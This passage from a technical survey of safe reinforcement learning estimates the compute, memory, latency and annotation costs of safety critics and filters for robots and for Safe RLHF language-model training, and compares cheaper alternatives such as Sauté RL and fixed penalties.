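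On a physical robot, the number of environment steps usually limits training more than computation does. At 20 actions per second, a million steps take almost 14 hours, not counting repairs after falls. SQRL's pre-training doubled the total number of steps for the four-legged robot and tripled it for the robotic hand. But a safety network can also save steps if it helps the policy learn faster, as SRPL did in its original experiments.

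### The delay before each action

A safety critic that only shapes training can be discarded afterwards, but a safety filter has to run for as long as the robot does. The computation the filter needs depends on how many actions it checks.

The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues scores 100 candidate actions at every step, or 100 million in a million-step run. With a network of the size above, each evaluation takes about 8,000 multiplications, so each step takes about 800,000. This adds little time if the critic scores all the candidates in one batch. If it scores them one after another, each call adds a fixed overhead, and at an assumed 0.2 milliseconds per call, 100 calls take 20 milliseconds.

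A filter that stops at the first acceptable action would use less computation. If half of the policy's proposals pass, it would need two evaluations on average. The filter of Bharadhwaj and colleagues can't stop early because it selects the candidate with the lowest predicted risk.

For robots that rely on cameras, most of the delay comes from turning images into features. The table compares the delay of three filters with the time available for each action.

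| Filter | What the timing covers | Delay | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) | Encoding the image, predicting the next state, choosing a safe action | 8.9–19.3 ms | 20 ms |
| *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) | Encoding the images and a written safety rule, scoring one action, choosing a safe one | about 43 ms | 50 ms |
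| *CrossSafe* | Encoding the images and the robot's own state | 59.8 ms | 40 ms |

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* concludes that its filters are fast enough for 50 actions per second. But the slowest leaves only 0.7 milliseconds per action for the task policy if the two run one after the other on the same processor. The filters, including the model that predicts the next state, take up 275 to 611 MB.

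The encoders in *CrossSafe* take longer to run than the 40 milliseconds between actions. A simulator can pause until they finish, but a physical robot would need faster hardware, a lower control rate or some way to overlap the steps. If the task policy already computes the same features, the filter can reuse them and only has to run the critic.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, encoding takes about 42 of the 43 milliseconds and the critic takes less than 0.5. One version of the filter also scores 100 randomly altered copies of the task policy's proposed action. At 0.4 milliseconds per call, scoring them separately would take 40 milliseconds, but only about 8 remain after encoding. The paper lists the delay as a limitation. When time is short, the robot can skip the altered copies and execute the safe policy's action directly. This was about as safe on most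 tasks, but the altered copies stay closer to the proposed action and so preserve more of the task policy's performance.

Ensembles multiply all of this computation. Twenty critics that each score 100 candidates make 2,000 evaluations per action. This may still be practical for small networks, and Keswani and colleagues describe the added training time of their method, which uses an ensemble of reward critics, as limited. Giving one network several output layers takes less computation, since each extra output in the small network above adds only 65 parameters. But the outputs depend on the same features, so they are more likely to be wrong in the same way, and their disagreement is a weaker indication of whether the estimate is reliable.

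### Language models

Standard RLHF with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, runs four networks during reinforcement learning. It trains the policy and the reward critic and keeps the reference model and the reward model frozen. Safe RLHF adds two networks, a frozen cost model and a cost critic that trains alongside the policy.

Dai and colleagues state that the reward and cost models each have 7 billion parameters, the same as the policy. They don't list the critics separately, but they calculate one advantage for reward and another for cost, which implies two value estimates. The figures below are based on the assumption that each critic is a separate network with 7 billion parameters.

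A frozen network needs about 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB. A network in training needs about 16, because the optimiser also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. That comes to 112 GB. The totals are

- standard RLHF: 2 × 112 + 2 × 14 = 252 GB
- Safe RLHF: 3 × 112 + 3 × 14 = 378 GB.

Safe RLHF therefore needs 50% more memory, and the cost critic accounts for 112 of the extra 126 GB. These calculated totals leave out the intermediate results of each layer, the context stored during text generation and temporary buffers. Dai and colleagues reduced the memory needed for intermediate results by recomputing many of them during training instead of storing them, which takes more time.

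Safe RLHF takes about half again as much computation as standard RLHF, if one pass of a network over a response counts as one unit and a training pass as three. In standard RLHF, writing the response takes one unit, and running it through the reference model, the reward model and the reward critic takes three more. Training the policy and the critic takes six, for a total of ten. Safe RLHF adds one unit for the cost model and four for the cost critic, which makes 15. Training time probably increases by less than half, because the policy has to write each response one token at a time, while the other networks can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

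The developer can discard everything except the policy after training, so the extra network doesn't slow down responses. Methods that trade off reward and cost during generation, such as LARA, instead add computation to each response, because choosing between eight responses means generating all eight and scoring each on both.

### Labels and tuning

A cost model also needs human labels. Dai and colleagues worked with a company that tested about 200 candidates and kept 70 as annotators. The researchers rechecked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. The annotators earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, and Dai and colleagues describe the overall financial cost as substantial.

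Judging harm separately also requires more judgments per prompt. With six responses, a single overall preference takes 15 judgments, one for each pair, whereas Safe RLHF needs 15 for helpfulness, 15 for harmlessness and six safety labels, or 36 in total. The effort probably increases by less than the number of judgments does, since annotators have to read the responses anyway. Each of the three rounds also needed new labels.

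Tuning can take more computation than the extra network. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights in their comparison with fixed penalties, which took seven training runs. A fixed-penalty run still needs the cost model, but it can use one critic for the combined score, so it takes 11 units of computation instead of the 15 for a run with a multiplier. Seven fixed-penalty runs take 77 units, about five times as much as one run with a multiplier. The multiplier also needs tuning. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the cost limit, the starting value of λ and its learning rate.

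### Cheaper ways to keep a safety estimate

For a 7-billion-parameter model, designs that keep a learned safety estimate differ widely in how much memory they need. The table gives the peak memory for weights and optimiser data, under the same assumptions as before.

| Design | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3 | 3 | 378 GB |
| Safe RLHF with one shared network for both critics | 2 | 3 | 266 GB |
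| Fixed penalty from a cost model, with one critic | 2 | 3 | 266 GB |
| Two-stage direct preference optimisation | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |

Sharing saves so much because the critics need separate parameters only in their last layer, which has a single output. The reward and cost models could share a network too, saving another 14 GB, but their two losses might then interfere with each other, as described earlier.

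Safe RLHF already freezes the cost model, which takes 14 GB of memory instead of the 112 GB needed to train it continuously. A frozen model can't adapt as the policy finds new kinds of harmful answers, so Dai and colleagues replaced it between rounds. For a small robot, freezing saves negligible memory, and the main benefit of reusing a trained network is faster early learning, as in SRPL's transfer experiment.

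Updating the safety network less often saves computation but not memory. Training the cost critic on every second batch would reduce the earlier total from 15 units to 13.5. Less frequent updates suit a network that only supplies an input, as in SRPL, better than a critic whose estimates must match the current policy.

The direct preference method of Du and colleagues needs the least memory because it trains one language model at a time and compares it with one frozen model. They count two trained models for their method and three for Safe RLHF, but they leave out Safe RLHF's critics, which understates the difference. The method is less certain to save time, since it retrains the final model each time it changes the multiplier. It also leaves the developer without a cost model that can score new responses.

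### Designs with no second network

If the environment already supplies a cost at each step, the agent can multiply it by a fixed weight, subtract the result from the reward, and train a single critic. PPOCost, an agent of this kind, is a baseline in two benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, *CRAX* (2026) and *HASARD* (2025). In one *HASARD* task, it earned as much reward as an unconstrained agent at a lower cost. But on most tasks at the same difficulty level, only an ordinary Lagrangian agent consistently kept its cost near the budget. The designer also has to search for the right weight.

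Sauté RL subtracts each cost from the budget during an episode and gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input. Once the remaining budget drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward. The extra input adds only 64 weights to a network with 64 units in its first layer. Sauté RL also applies the budget to each episode instead of to the average across episodes, so an agent that has used nine of its ten permitted contacts can become more careful.

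The remaining budget reflects past harm but doesn't predict future harm. On the slippery bridge, it stays the same until the robot falls, when it is too late to act. Mani and colleagues suspect that this explains Sauté RL's uneven results in their experiments. The table compares those results with the results of two methods that use a safety critic.

| Task | Measure | Sauté RL | PID Lagrangian | CPO |
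|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Return | 3.63 | 2.96 | 6.25 |
| PointGoal1 | Violations per 100 steps | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.61 |
| Turning a pen | Return | 3,831 | 4,809 | 4,154 |
| Turning a pen | Pens dropped in training | 9,100 | 6,629 | 6,667 |
| Driving | Success rate | 8.0% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Driving | Total cost in training | 10,170 | 2,471 | 2,715 |

On PointGoal1, where the budget allows ten violations, Sauté RL did about as well as the PID Lagrangian agent. On the pen and driving tasks, where the budget allows at most one, it had far more failures. Adding SRPL's network reduced dropped pens from 9,100 to 6,316, which suggests the missing prediction was at least part of the problem. Sauté RL was also inconsistent in *HASARD*, where it often exceeded the cost limit.

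**Ending the episode at failure** penalizes the agent automatically, because it loses all the reward it could still have earned. A robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 loses up to 100 when it falls. This method needs no extra parameters, but the size of the penalty depends on the reward, not on how much risk the operator accepts. On the bridge, an unconstrained robot still crosses every time, even though a fall ends the trip.

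The penalty can even have the wrong sign. If the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal and still has 50 steps to go, falling over immediately ends the episode and saves it 50 points. Adding a large penalty for failure fixes this but can make the robot overcautious, as in Island Navigation, where stepping into the water ended the episode and also carried a penalty.

An agent can also keep a budget and a multiplier but judge each action by the recorded costs that followed it instead of by a critic's prediction. Recorded costs are noisy, though. Each crossing of the bridge gives a cost of 0 or 1, so estimating the 9.75% risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 880 crossings, with roughly 86 falls. A safety critic can combine evidence from similar states and actions, so it may need far fewer visits to any one of them.
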